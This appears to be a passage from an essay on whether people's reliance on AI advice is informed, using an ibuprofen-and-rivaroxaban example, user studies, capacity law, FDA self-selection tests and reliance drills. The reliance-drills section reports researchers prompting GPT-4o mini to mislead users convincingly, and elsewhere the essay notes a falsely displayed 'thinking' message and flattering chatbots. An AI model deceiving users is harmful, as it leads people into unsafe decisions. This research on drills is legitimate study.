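The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is the easiest measure to add and probably the weakest. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was required for some and optional for the rest. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it, though some of them may already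 have been suspicious.

More specific disclosures have had mixed results. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI system's verdicts on 15 images of skin lesions. Each person first read one of five introductions, one of which gave examples of how slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the verdict. People who saw these examples differed from people who saw none in how closely their trust in individual verdicts matched the system's performance, but only on some measures. Their overall trust in the system did not reliably differ. The particular set of images people saw mattered more than the introduction.

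The study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have relied on the verdicts differently. Trust did not become better matched to performance over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since participants never learned which verdicts were right. It is unclear how knowing that brightness affects the verdict would help a layperson, other than by prompting them to take a second photo. A system's warning about a limit is probably more useful if it appears when the limit matters and explains what to do about it. "I don't know what other medicines you take" is of little use on a sign-up page, but next to an answer about painkillers it could remind the woman of what she left out.

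### Making people think first

Some designs slow people down so they have to think for themselves. These are called cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. One group had to answer before seeing the suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third had to click a button to get it.

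These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. A hospital can require its staff to use an irritating design, but someone at home who has to wait 30 seconds for each answer will probably use another chatbot. A consumer product would therefore have to limit these designs to questions where a mistake could do serious harm.

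An easy but optional way to verify answers helps only the people who use it. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. 82 participants looked at web pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether someone checked depended very little on the question. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how much people checked.

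Checking did not reliably help either. Visiting more non-AI web pages did not predict more right answers, perhaps because the researchers had written questions on which online sources conflict. Consulting a second AI tool predicted more right answers, but mainly when the first chatbot was right. When the first chatbot was wrong, neither kind of checking had a detectable benefit. The two AI tools may have made the same mistakes.

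### Adapting to the user's trust

All of these measures treat every user alike, although one user may accept all of an AI's advice and another almost none. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that changes its behaviour based on how much the user trusts it. Participants worked through 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's advice and stated confidence. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from lists of symptoms.

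The doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that they had initially disagreed with, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

When a user rated their trust below 5, the assistant added reasons for its next recommendation, and when the rating was above 8, it added reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. The supporting reasons raised accuracy by 10 to 19% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons raised it by 8 to 20% when trust was high. Giving everyone the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. In another test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, users with low trust rejected 44% of correct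 advice instead of 65%, and users with high trust followed 42% of wrong advice instead of 56%.

Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Part of the benefit may have come from having time to think, because people who received supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test, making highly trusting users pause for ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance. Showing distrustful users a message that the AI was thinking did not help. The message was also false, because the system did no extra work while the message was on the screen.

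High trust isn't always a problem, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. If a system is far better than the user, it could talk them out of right answers by arguing against its own advice whenever they trust it. A better rule would depend on the gap between the user's trust and the system's reliability on that kind of question, but the developer would need to know both.

### Clarifying questions and a warm manner

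When users leave out information, an AI system can ask for it, but asking has a side effect. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of each participant's three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

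People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the recommendation, 55 seconds on average instead of 81, and accepted more recommendations unchanged. The share accepted rose from 61% to 76% for good recommendations and from 39% to 52% for faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. People who were asked about installation, for example, seem to have assumed that the assistant had dealt with it.

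The experiment deliberately kept the number of faults the same in both groups, so it measured the drawback of asking questions but not the main benefit, which is better advice. If people accept 52% of faulty recommendations after questions and 39% without them, as they did in the experiment, the questions have to prevent a quarter of the faults just to keep people from accepting more faulty recommendations overall. Asking about blood thinners before recommending ibuprofen should easily prevent that many, but asking whether someone prefers tablets or gel might not, and it could leave them with the impression that the chatbot had considered their medical history.

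A friendly manner can have a similar effect with no such benefit. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The other half had a neutral chatbot that gave the same facts. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high in the friendly group. That group didn't give significantly fewer right answers, probably because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose another wrong one. Liao and Sundar likewise found that people thought false health information was more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Warmth can be useful, particularly for someone frightened about their health, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right.

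### What a model can know about a user from text

The adaptive assistant worked because users kept reporting their trust, which hardly anyone does in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with users' reports. None of the methods scored above 0.5 at identifying moments of high or low trust, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The methods also used information that a chatbot rarely has, including the user's first answer and the correct answer.

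On-screen behaviour gives better clues to overreliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people as they completed a quiz, a summary and a travel plan with a chatbot. The chatbot's answers contained planted errors. People who missed the errors tended to skip the instructions, paste in whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's answers, while those who caught them tended to read the task closely first and edit what they pasted.

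A language model that receives only the user's messages has access to almost none of this. It can detect when a user expresses doubt and asks a follow-up question, but some of the people who relied most heavily on the chatbot did that and then accepted the error. "Are you sure?" is therefore poor evidence that a user is checking. A statement of distrust is no better, because people in other experiments often followed AI advice they said they didn't trust.

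A user's message contains more information about the decision than about the person making it. The woman's question about a painkiller doesn't show whether she has read the leaflet in the box or already has a tablet in her hand. But the system can detect that she hasn't mentioned any other medicine and that some medicines would change the answer, so it can ask what else she takes without judging how trusting she is. If the system keeps a memory of earlier conversations, it may even have a record of the rivaroxaban.

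### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers have published rules for how their models should handle reliance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It counts reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

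The constitution also asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to protect users' ability to reason for themselves. The document compares trust in an AI with trust in a doctor or an encyclopedia. It argues that people can properly depend on sources they can't check if those sources are reliable and people's trust is sensitive to whether they are.

That last condition is close to what informed reliance requires. It doesn't require that users would, on reflection, endorse having relied on the model. Such endorsement is more useful for deciding what a model should encourage than for testing what a user knows. On reflection, the woman would presumably be happy to have relied on a chatbot only if it had asked about her other medicines. But the model has to predict this before she has reflected, and it will predict badly without the information she left out.

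OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is more concrete about uncertainty. The versions published in 2025 tell models to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. They rank responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. They also tell models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user for more information, and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

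In the ibuprofen example, the OpenAI rules favour asking, because a wrong assumption could lead to a serious bleed and the user can answer in seconds. Neither document shows how its developer's models behave in practice. A developer could test this by giving a model questions that omit an important fact and counting how often it asks for that fact.

### Whether it is condescending to check

Some users will object to any of this. An adult who asks whether she can take ibuprofen wants an answer, and a chatbot that first made her explain what a blood thinner does would treat her like a child. Anthropic's constitution warns Claude against condescension about people's ability to handle information and make their own decisions. The ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggest that many people dislike being made to think, even in mild ways.

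A more serious objection is that this is manipulation. An assistant that estimates a user's trust and adjusts its arguments accordingly is trying to change what she does, and she may not know it. A bank could use the same estimate to decide when to promote its funds to a customer. Srinivasan and Thomason reject using their method to mislead people and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Disclosure would remove the secrecy, but a user who knows that the assistant raises doubts whenever she seems too trusting may start to discount those doubts. She would also find it harder to tell what the system's honest assessment is.

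Neither objection has much force against asking for a missing fact. A pharmacist asks what else a customer takes before selling them ibuprofen, and few customers feel insulted, because the question is about the medicine and the reply could change the advice. A chatbot's questions can be judged the same way. If no answer the user could give would change the recommendation, the question only tests the user and needs some other justification. Asking what other medicines the user takes could change the recommendation, but quizzing them on how anticoagulants work would not, at least if they only want to know whether to take a tablet.

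This defence doesn't cover forced delays or arguments chosen according to how much the user trusts the system. These may still be justified where a mistake would be grave, but only if there is evidence that they prevent harm, and users should be able to find out that they are being used.

### Two answers about ibuprofen

Suppose the woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain and doesn't mention the rivaroxaban. A poor answer might read:

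> I'm sorry your back is hurting! Yes, ibuprofen is a good choice because it blocks the chemicals that cause inflammation, which eases both pain and swelling. It's best to take it with food and follow the dose on the packet. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so it's a good idea to consult a professional if you have concerns.

Most of this answer is true, and it would not harm most people who ask. But the friendly opening and the explanation make it more persuasive without giving her anything to check. The warning at the end applies equally to every answer the chatbot gives, and telling her to consult someone if she has concerns doesn't address the danger that she has none.

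A better answer would be:

> Do you take any other medicines, especially a blood thinner such as rivaroxaban, apixaban or warfarin? If you do, you'd need to check with a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. You'd also need to check first if you're pregnant, have had a stomach ulcer, or have heart or kidney problems. If none of this applies, ibuprofen at the dose on the packet is a common choice for short-term back pain.

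In this answer, the system asks for the missing fact and explains what follows from it, so the user is still protected if she closes the window without replying. Naming the drugs matters because she may recognize the name on her prescription without thinking of the drug as a blood thinner. People who take nothing else still get their answer and only have to read three extra sentences.

If she replies that she takes rivaroxaban, the chatbot should tell her plainly not to add ibuprofen without advice, link to the NHS page on her medicine and suggest asking a pharmacist about another painkiller. At two in the morning it should also tell her who she can ring while the pharmacy is shut. If it mistakenly tells her she can take ibuprofen, the error is worse than if it had never asked about her medicine, because she now has reason to think it took her answer into account. The link would then be her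 best chance of catching the mistake, but most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked one.

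## Tests of whether a person is competent to rely on advice in a given decision

Even a well-designed chatbot will have some users who can't judge its advice on a particular question. Three kinds of test can be used to identify them. A status test uses a category the person belongs to, such as being under 18 or holding a pharmacist's licence. Under an outcome test, a bad enough choice counts as a sign that the person wasn't fit to make it. A functional test checks whether the person can handle the information the decision depends on.

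A woman who takes a blood thinner and asks about ibuprofen passes the usual status test because she is an adult. She passes an outcome test if she doesn't take the ibuprofen, whatever her reason. To pass a functional test, she has to be able to recognize that her blood thinner matters to the question and act on that.

The three tests gave conflicting results in an English case from 1993. Doctors wanted to amputate the gangrenous leg of a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia. He was a patient at Broadmoor secure hospital and believed that he had been a great doctor. The doctors put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%, but he refused to have it. A judge who went by his diagnosis or by the likely result of his choice would have found him incompetent. The High Court instead asked whether he could take in the information, believe it and weigh it. It found that he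 could, and barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent.

### The functional test in English law

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, put a similar test into statute. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
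- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

The test of capacity applies to one decision at a time. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide to the law by the charity Mind, explains that someone may have capacity for simple decisions but not for a complicated one, such as whether to move into a care home. Family and friends can judge capacity for everyday matters, while a doctor may have to judge it for medical treatment. Under the Act, nobody may infer that a person lacks capacity merely because of their age or appearance, or because they make an unwise decision.

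A person is presumed to have capacity, and whoever denies it must prove otherwise on the balance of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes it as a moral failure either to leave someone who can't decide unprotected or to take a decision away from someone who can. Without evidence either way, the presumption favours letting the person decide.

Passing this test does not make a person's reliance informed. The woman has no impairment of the mind, so she has capacity under the Act however little she knows about painkillers. The Act also concerns what people are able to understand, with simple language or visual aids if necessary. If she understood the risk of bleeding as soon as a pharmacist explained it, she had always been able to understand it, but she was uninformed until then. The third item on the list is the most useful for judging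 reliance on AI. Skitka's students could understand and remember that their automated aid sometimes failed, but most didn't use that knowledge when it mattered.

### Whether the standard should rise with the stakes

American psychiatrists and psychologists often use a slightly different list. In 1988, Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described four abilities: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, and reasoning with it. The English list leaves appreciation implicit. A woman may be able to explain that ibuprofen is risky for people on blood thinners but not apply this to herself, because she thinks of her own blood thinner, rivaroxaban, as her "leg tablet". Appelbaum and Grisso later published an interview that clinicians can use to rate each ability. It has no pass mark, so the clinician still has to decide how much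 ability is enough.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1989 that the standard for competence should rise with the danger of the choice. Any standard will exclude some competent people and admit some incompetent ones, and admitting an incompetent person does more harm when the choice is more dangerous. On this view, a patient may be competent to accept a safe, life-saving operation but not to refuse it.

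Several critics find that conclusion absurd. Mark Wicclair, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected that a patient who understands enough to accept also understands enough to refuse, since both are answers to the same question. A dangerous choice may also be easy to understand. And a doctor who dislikes a refusal could raise the standard until the patient fails, which would amount to an outcome test. Culver and Gert would rather have doctors admit that they sometimes overrule a competent person's irrational choice. Buchanan and Brock can reply that a finding of competence is a decision to let the person's choice stand, so it must consider how the choice would affect that person.

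One compromise is to require the same ability whatever the stakes, but more evidence of it when a mistake would be serious. This seems the better approach for AI advice. Nobody needs evidence that a user can judge a film recommendation, but if a chatbot tells people which medicines they can combine, one would want to know how many users notice when the advice doesn't fit them. The compromise also avoids calling the woman competent to follow the advice but incompetent to reject it.

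### Explaining it back

Doctors and nurses can test understanding by asking patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. In this method, called teach-back, the clinician corrects any misunderstanding and asks again until the patient gets it right. A study cited in *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) shows the need for it. In that study, 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of patients could state it correctly.

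Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and found that teach-back was effective in 19, although they rated only four studies as high quality. In one reviewed study, 86% of 42 hospital patients with lung disease used their inhalers correctly after one round of teach-back, and all did after a second. In another, emergency patients who had teach-back remembered 82% of their discharge instructions, compared with 70% for patients who did not.

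But the effect may fade. In a study of people with diabetes, those who had teach-back as well as ordinary teaching remembered more immediately afterwards than those who had ordinary teaching alone, but no more two weeks later. Better knowledge also doesn't always lead to better health. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found fairly consistent gains in knowledge and self-care, but less consistent effects on whether patients returned to hospital.

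*Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study in which junior doctors believed they used teach-back to check understanding 60% of the time. They did so 2.5% of the time, and 53% after training. A hospital that wanted to show that its patients understood advice would therefore need recordings or notes, because its doctors' word would be poor evidence.

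Rosa and colleagues stress that teach-back tests how well the clinician explained, not the patient's ability. A patient who answers wrongly hears a better explanation and tries again. Teach-back is therefore a good way to produce understanding, but a patient who succeeds on the third attempt may have learned only which answer the clinician expects.

### Choosing a medicine from its label

Drug companies sometimes have to test the public's understanding before they can sell a medicine without a prescription. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may recommend a self-selection study, in which people read the label and decide whether the drug is right for them, without taking it. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts the results into four groups:

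| | The drug suits them | The drug doesn't suit them |
|---|---|---|
| **They choose to take it** | Right (A) | Wrong (B) |
| **They choose not to** | Wrong (C) | Right (D) |

The company can measure the share of correct choices among all participants, among those who chose the drug, or among those who should avoid it. FDA wants the company to choose the measure and set a target before the study begins. The study succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target, so a small study can still fail when the share it observed is above the target.

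Under the guidance, the interviewer starts with an open question, such as whether it is okay for the participant to use the medicine, and then asks why they say that. The interviewer asks about medical history afterwards, because asking about diabetes first would hint that it matters. A company can agree in advance to count some apparent mistakes as correct. For example, a 54-year-old who knows that a drug is for people aged 55 and over might still choose it because their birthday is next month.

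Merck failed such a test with lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*, about 72% of more than 1,400 people correctly judged whether the drug was right for them. Most of those who judged correctly turned it down. In one group of 662, 439 people rightly turned it down and only 34 rightly chose it. FDA's advisers voted 11–2 that the study did not show that consumers could choose properly.

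A later project let software make the judgement. Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* describes a study in which 500 people entered their medical history and test results into a web app, which told them whether they could take rosuvastatin, a drug of the same type. The app's result matched a clinician's in 96.2% of cases, although only 81% of participants had answered every question correctly. However, 458 of the 481 matches were refusals, and an app that refused everyone would have matched clinicians in about 92% of cases. The app cleared 26 people, and clinicians disagreed about three of them.

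In a longer trial called TACTiC, 1,196 people used the app to obtain the drug over six months. The app's first result matched the clinician's for 90.7% of them. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024) notes that AstraZeneca, which makes the drug, paid for the trial, and that people without internet access could not use such an app.

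FDA has since created a way to bring products like this to market. Under FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a company can sell a drug without a prescription if buyers must first complete an extra step, such as an online questionnaire. The company has to show that a label alone would not be enough and that the extra step works. As of November 2026, FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product* listed no approved drug of this kind.

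These apps don't test whether buyers understand the drug. Someone can enter their blood pressure correctly and get the right result without knowing why blood pressure matters. Correct use may be enough for safety, and FDA approval would give the buyer a good reason to follow the app's advice. But the buyer would still need to know the common signs that the advice no longer applies, such as a new prescription.

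### Tests for investors

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that sell complex products without giving advice to ask customers about their knowledge and experience, and to assess whether they understand the risks of that type of product. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the customer, who can usually still buy it. The firm can assume that professional clients understand the risks, so their status is enough to pass this test. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, advises firms not to rely on customers' ratings of their own knowledge.

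The rules that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2023 are stricter. They cover high-risk investments that firms promote to the general public, such as peer-to-peer loans and, since October of that year, cryptoassets. A customer who fails the test can't invest. They can retake it with different questions, but after a second failure they have to wait at least 24 hours before another attempt.

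There seems to be little public evidence that customers who pass these tests later make better investments. The firm running the test also earns money when people pass, so it has a reason to make the questions easy. A drug company also benefits from a good result, but it has to submit its study to the FDA before it can sell the drug.

### Age prediction as a status test

OpenAI has run a status test on ChatGPT's consumer accounts since 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). A program estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may consider the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. It can override the date of birth the user gave.

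If the program predicts that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra safeguards on subjects such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and extreme dieting. The prediction can change over time, so OpenAI may move an adult's account after months of ordinary use. The adult can reverse this by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an identity document.

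Age is a sensible criterion for these safeguards because they exist to protect children and an outside company can check a user's age. But age is a poor measure of whether someone can judge a particular piece of advice. A 17-year-old who has taken a blood thinner for two years may know more about ibuprofen than an adult who started taking one last week, but has no way to show this because Persona only checks age.

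### Planting mistakes

None of these tests shows whether a person would catch a mistake in an AI's advice. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing this directly with reliance drills, in which an organisation secretly plants mistakes in the AI advice its staff receive and records whether they reject the faulty advice. Many companies already do something similar by sending employees fake scam emails.

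The organisation first chooses a mistake that is serious but not too obvious, then assesses the risk of the drill. After running it, the organisation checks that no harm resulted and helps people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning. A language model can produce the mistakes. When Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user convincingly, it attributed a heart sound to the wrong heart defect, though it usually answers that question correctly.

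Hunter and colleagues' main example is a medical practice where doctors send patients emails drafted by an AI. About one draft in a thousand would contain a planted medical error, and the system would block that draft if the doctor tried to send it. Some settings are too dangerous for this, so they would allow drills for nuclear command only in a separate training environment.

Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly than most, as following AI advice on a problem that one would have solved better alone. Under this definition, a drill has to use mistakes that the person could have avoided. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, and she has never heard that the two interact, her failure to catch the mistake shows that she lacked a fact, not that the chatbot made her careless. Either problem would make her reliance uninformed, but more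 vigilance would only help with carelessness.

A doctor who rejected every draft would pass every drill, so a fair test also has to include good advice and count how often people reject it. RAIR and RSR do this by scoring separately how well people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could make people too sceptical. They propose a trial with at least about 150 medical students to see whether one or two drills reduce over-reliance without lowering overall scores, but they have not run it.

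### Whether AI literacy is enough

A general test of AI literacy would take much less effort, since a person could take it once and use the result for every decision. Such tests cover topics like what a language model is and whether it can invent facts. Many are questionnaires on which people rate their own skills.

There is little direct evidence that a high score predicts good reliance in a particular decision, and some reason to doubt it. When Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues gave 246 people law school admission problems to solve with ChatGPT, those with higher AI literacy scores judged their own performance less accurately. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who considered themselves experienced in the subject were no better than others at resisting the chatbot's false arguments.

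If the woman understands AI in general, she may remember that the chatbot has only her question to go on, but that knowledge won't help her see that she needs to mention rivaroxaban. An AI engineer who had just started taking the drug might get full marks on the literacy test and make the same mistake. The woman's neighbour, who has never used a chatbot but has taken warfarin for ten years, might spot the problem immediately.

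### A test for the ibuprofen question

A test for this decision could follow FDA's method. The developer recruits people who take a blood thinner and people who don't, and asks them all to imagine having back pain. Each types a question to the chatbot in their own words and reads the answer. An interviewer then asks seven questions while the answer is still on the screen.

| Question | What it tests | A good answer from the woman |
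|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it okay for you to take ibuprofen for this? | Her decision | "Not until I've asked a pharmacist." |
| 2. Why do you say that? | Whether she used the relevant facts | "I take rivaroxaban, and the two together can cause bleeding." |
| 3. How would you know whether the chatbot's answer is right? | Her reason for relying on it | "The NHS page says the same, and I can ring the pharmacy." |
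| 4. What would it need to know about you to answer well? | Whether she can notice a missing fact | "What else I take." |
| 5. What could happen if the answer were wrong for you? | The stakes | "I could have a serious bleed." |
| 6. A friend takes apixaban, another blood thinner, and wants naproxen, a painkiller like ibuprofen. What would you tell her? | Whether she can apply what she knows to a new case | "Check first, for the same reason." |
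| 7. Which medicines do you take? | The fact needed to mark question 1 | "Rivaroxaban." |

Questions 4 to 7 contain hints, so the interviewer asks them after she has committed to a decision and a reason. Asking about her medicines first would remind her of what she forgot to tell the chatbot.

Question 1 tests whether her reliance would be appropriate, and the next five test whether it would be informed. Someone on a blood thinner who answers no to question 1 because she dislikes tablets has made the right choice, but her reason won't protect her next time. Another might answer yes and explain that her specialist, who knows she takes rivaroxaban, approved a short course. The developer should agree in advance to count that answer as correct, as FDA does for the 54-year-old.

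The developer could include a reliance drill by showing some participants a planted answer that wrongly says ibuprofen is fine with rivaroxaban. Nobody would take a tablet, and the interviewer would correct the mistake before anyone left. For people who don't take a blood thinner and have no other reason to avoid ibuprofen, yes is the correct answer, so their responses show whether the chatbot's warnings scare people off unnecessarily.

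Suppose 200 participants take a blood thinner and 180 of them make the right decision. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93%. Under FDA's rule, the developer would meet a target of 80% but miss a target of 90%, even though 90% of participants chose correctly.

This tests a product on a sample of users. It would be unreasonable to put all seven questions to every customer who wants a painkiller. The FDA also warns that choices in a self-selection study don't necessarily predict what people do in practice. A participant in a quiet room with an interviewer is probably more careful than someone in pain at night.

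### How many mistakes it takes

Testing one person is much harder than testing a product, because a single person encounters few mistakes. Suppose a hospital plants ten errors in the advice one doctor receives, and she catches eight. She scores 80%, but the Wilson method, a standard calculation for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%. The test therefore can't show whether she is excellent at catching errors or misses about half of them.

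If a hospital requires a doctor to catch at least eight of ten errors to pass a test, it will often misjudge her competence. A doctor who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about 32% of the time, and one who catches only 60% would pass about 17% of the time.

The number of errors needed for a given precision is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ w²

Here p is the share of errors the person catches and w is the acceptable margin either way. With p at 0.8 and w at 0.1, n is about 61. If the doctor catches 48 of 60 errors, the interval is about 68% to 88%.

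Testing whether a doctor catches an AI system's errors would take a long time if the hospital waited for errors to occur naturally. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, it takes about 3,000 decisions to collect 60 errors. At an error rate of 0.2% it would take 30,000, so the wait gets longer as systems improve. The 60 errors would also have to be similar, because a doctor who catches wrong doses may overlook wrong diagnoses. Measuring both to the same precision would take twice as many errors.

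Planting errors shortens the wait, but planting many changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A doctor who expects an error in every second recommendation will likewise be more alert than usual. But at the rate of one in a thousand that Hunter and colleagues suggest, 60 planted errors would take 60,000 emails, or about nine years for a doctor who sends 30 each working day.

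With so little evidence about any one person, the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a doctor must catch at least 70% of errors, and she catches eight of ten planted in a test. Neither the hospital nor her critics can show with 95% confidence whether she meets the standard. A court that only has to decide what is more likely than not could still reach a finding, but ten planted errors would be weak evidence for it.

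Pooling results across people solves the numerical problem for a developer or a hospital. Sixty doctors who each meet one planted error, or 200 participants in the ibuprofen study, give a fairly precise figure for the group, though not for any one person.

### Objections to testing

Someone who has memorised that "ask a pharmacist" is always a safe answer can give it without understanding anything. The British investment rules require the questions to change between attempts, which helps, as does asking for a reason or presenting a new case. A memorised rule can still be useful. If the woman remembers never to take ibuprofen with rivaroxaban, she will avoid this mistake whether or not she can explain the rule. The rule won't help if the packet shows only a brand name she doesn't recognise, or if the painkiller is naproxen.

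Tests also take time and money. FDA estimates that developing a nonprescription drug costs $47.3 million with an extra step for buyers and $31.1 million without one. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff who dislike drills may switch to AI tools that their employer can't monitor. FDA limits the burden by approving an extra step only if the company shows that a label alone is insufficient. Some companies asked to provide only a rationale for the step, but FDA declined because unnecessary steps keep people from medicines they could use safely. The same rule would suit AI products, so a developer should try giving a clearer answer before making users take a test.

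A test may exclude the people who have the least access to other help. People who read poorly may fail because of how the questions are worded, and people without a smartphone can't take an online test. FDA expects companies to include enough people with limited literacy in their studies. In the 500-person study of the statin app, results matched the clinician's for 96.4% of the 83 participants with limited literacy, about the same as for everyone else. In the larger trial, however, only 4.1% of participants had limited literacy. FDA's rule also lets a prescription version stay on the market for anyone who can't complete the extra step, although those people then have to see a doctor. A chatbot that turned someone away after a failed test would also need to offer an alternative, such as a pharmacist's number.

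The hardest objection to answer is that AI models change. A person may learn exactly where one version goes wrong, and then the developer replaces it. FDA faces a milder form of this problem with labels. It may recommend a new self-selection study after a label changes substantially, and it suggests that buyers might have to repeat a questionnaire every three months or so. A developer could likewise repeat the ibuprofen study with new participants whenever it released a model that answered such questions differently.

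Some of what the test measures would still hold after the chatbot was updated. The woman would still know which medicines she takes and what a bleed could do to her, so only her reasons for relying on the chatbot would need checking again. A doctor's record in reliance drills is less likely to stay valid after an update, because it depends on the kinds of mistakes a particular model makes. If one email in a thousand contained a planted error, the hospital would have replaced that model many times before the doctor had seen 60 of them.

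## Rules that make the user answer for relying on AI

After something has gone wrong, a court has a chat log or a screenshot, the user's own account, and whatever the company produces. It almost never has a test result showing how well the user could judge the AI's advice. The court often has to decide whether relying on the advice was reasonable, meaning whether a sensible person in the same position might have done the same. A person can meet that standard while knowing almost nothing about the system.

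### A refund from Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The airline actually refused applications made after travel, as stated on a page the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

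Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal claim. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the tribunal treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly giving someone false information that they act on to their cost. The person making this claim has to show, as more likely than not, that:

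- the other party owed them a duty of care
- what it told them was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it was careless in telling them
- they reasonably relied on it
- they lost something as a result

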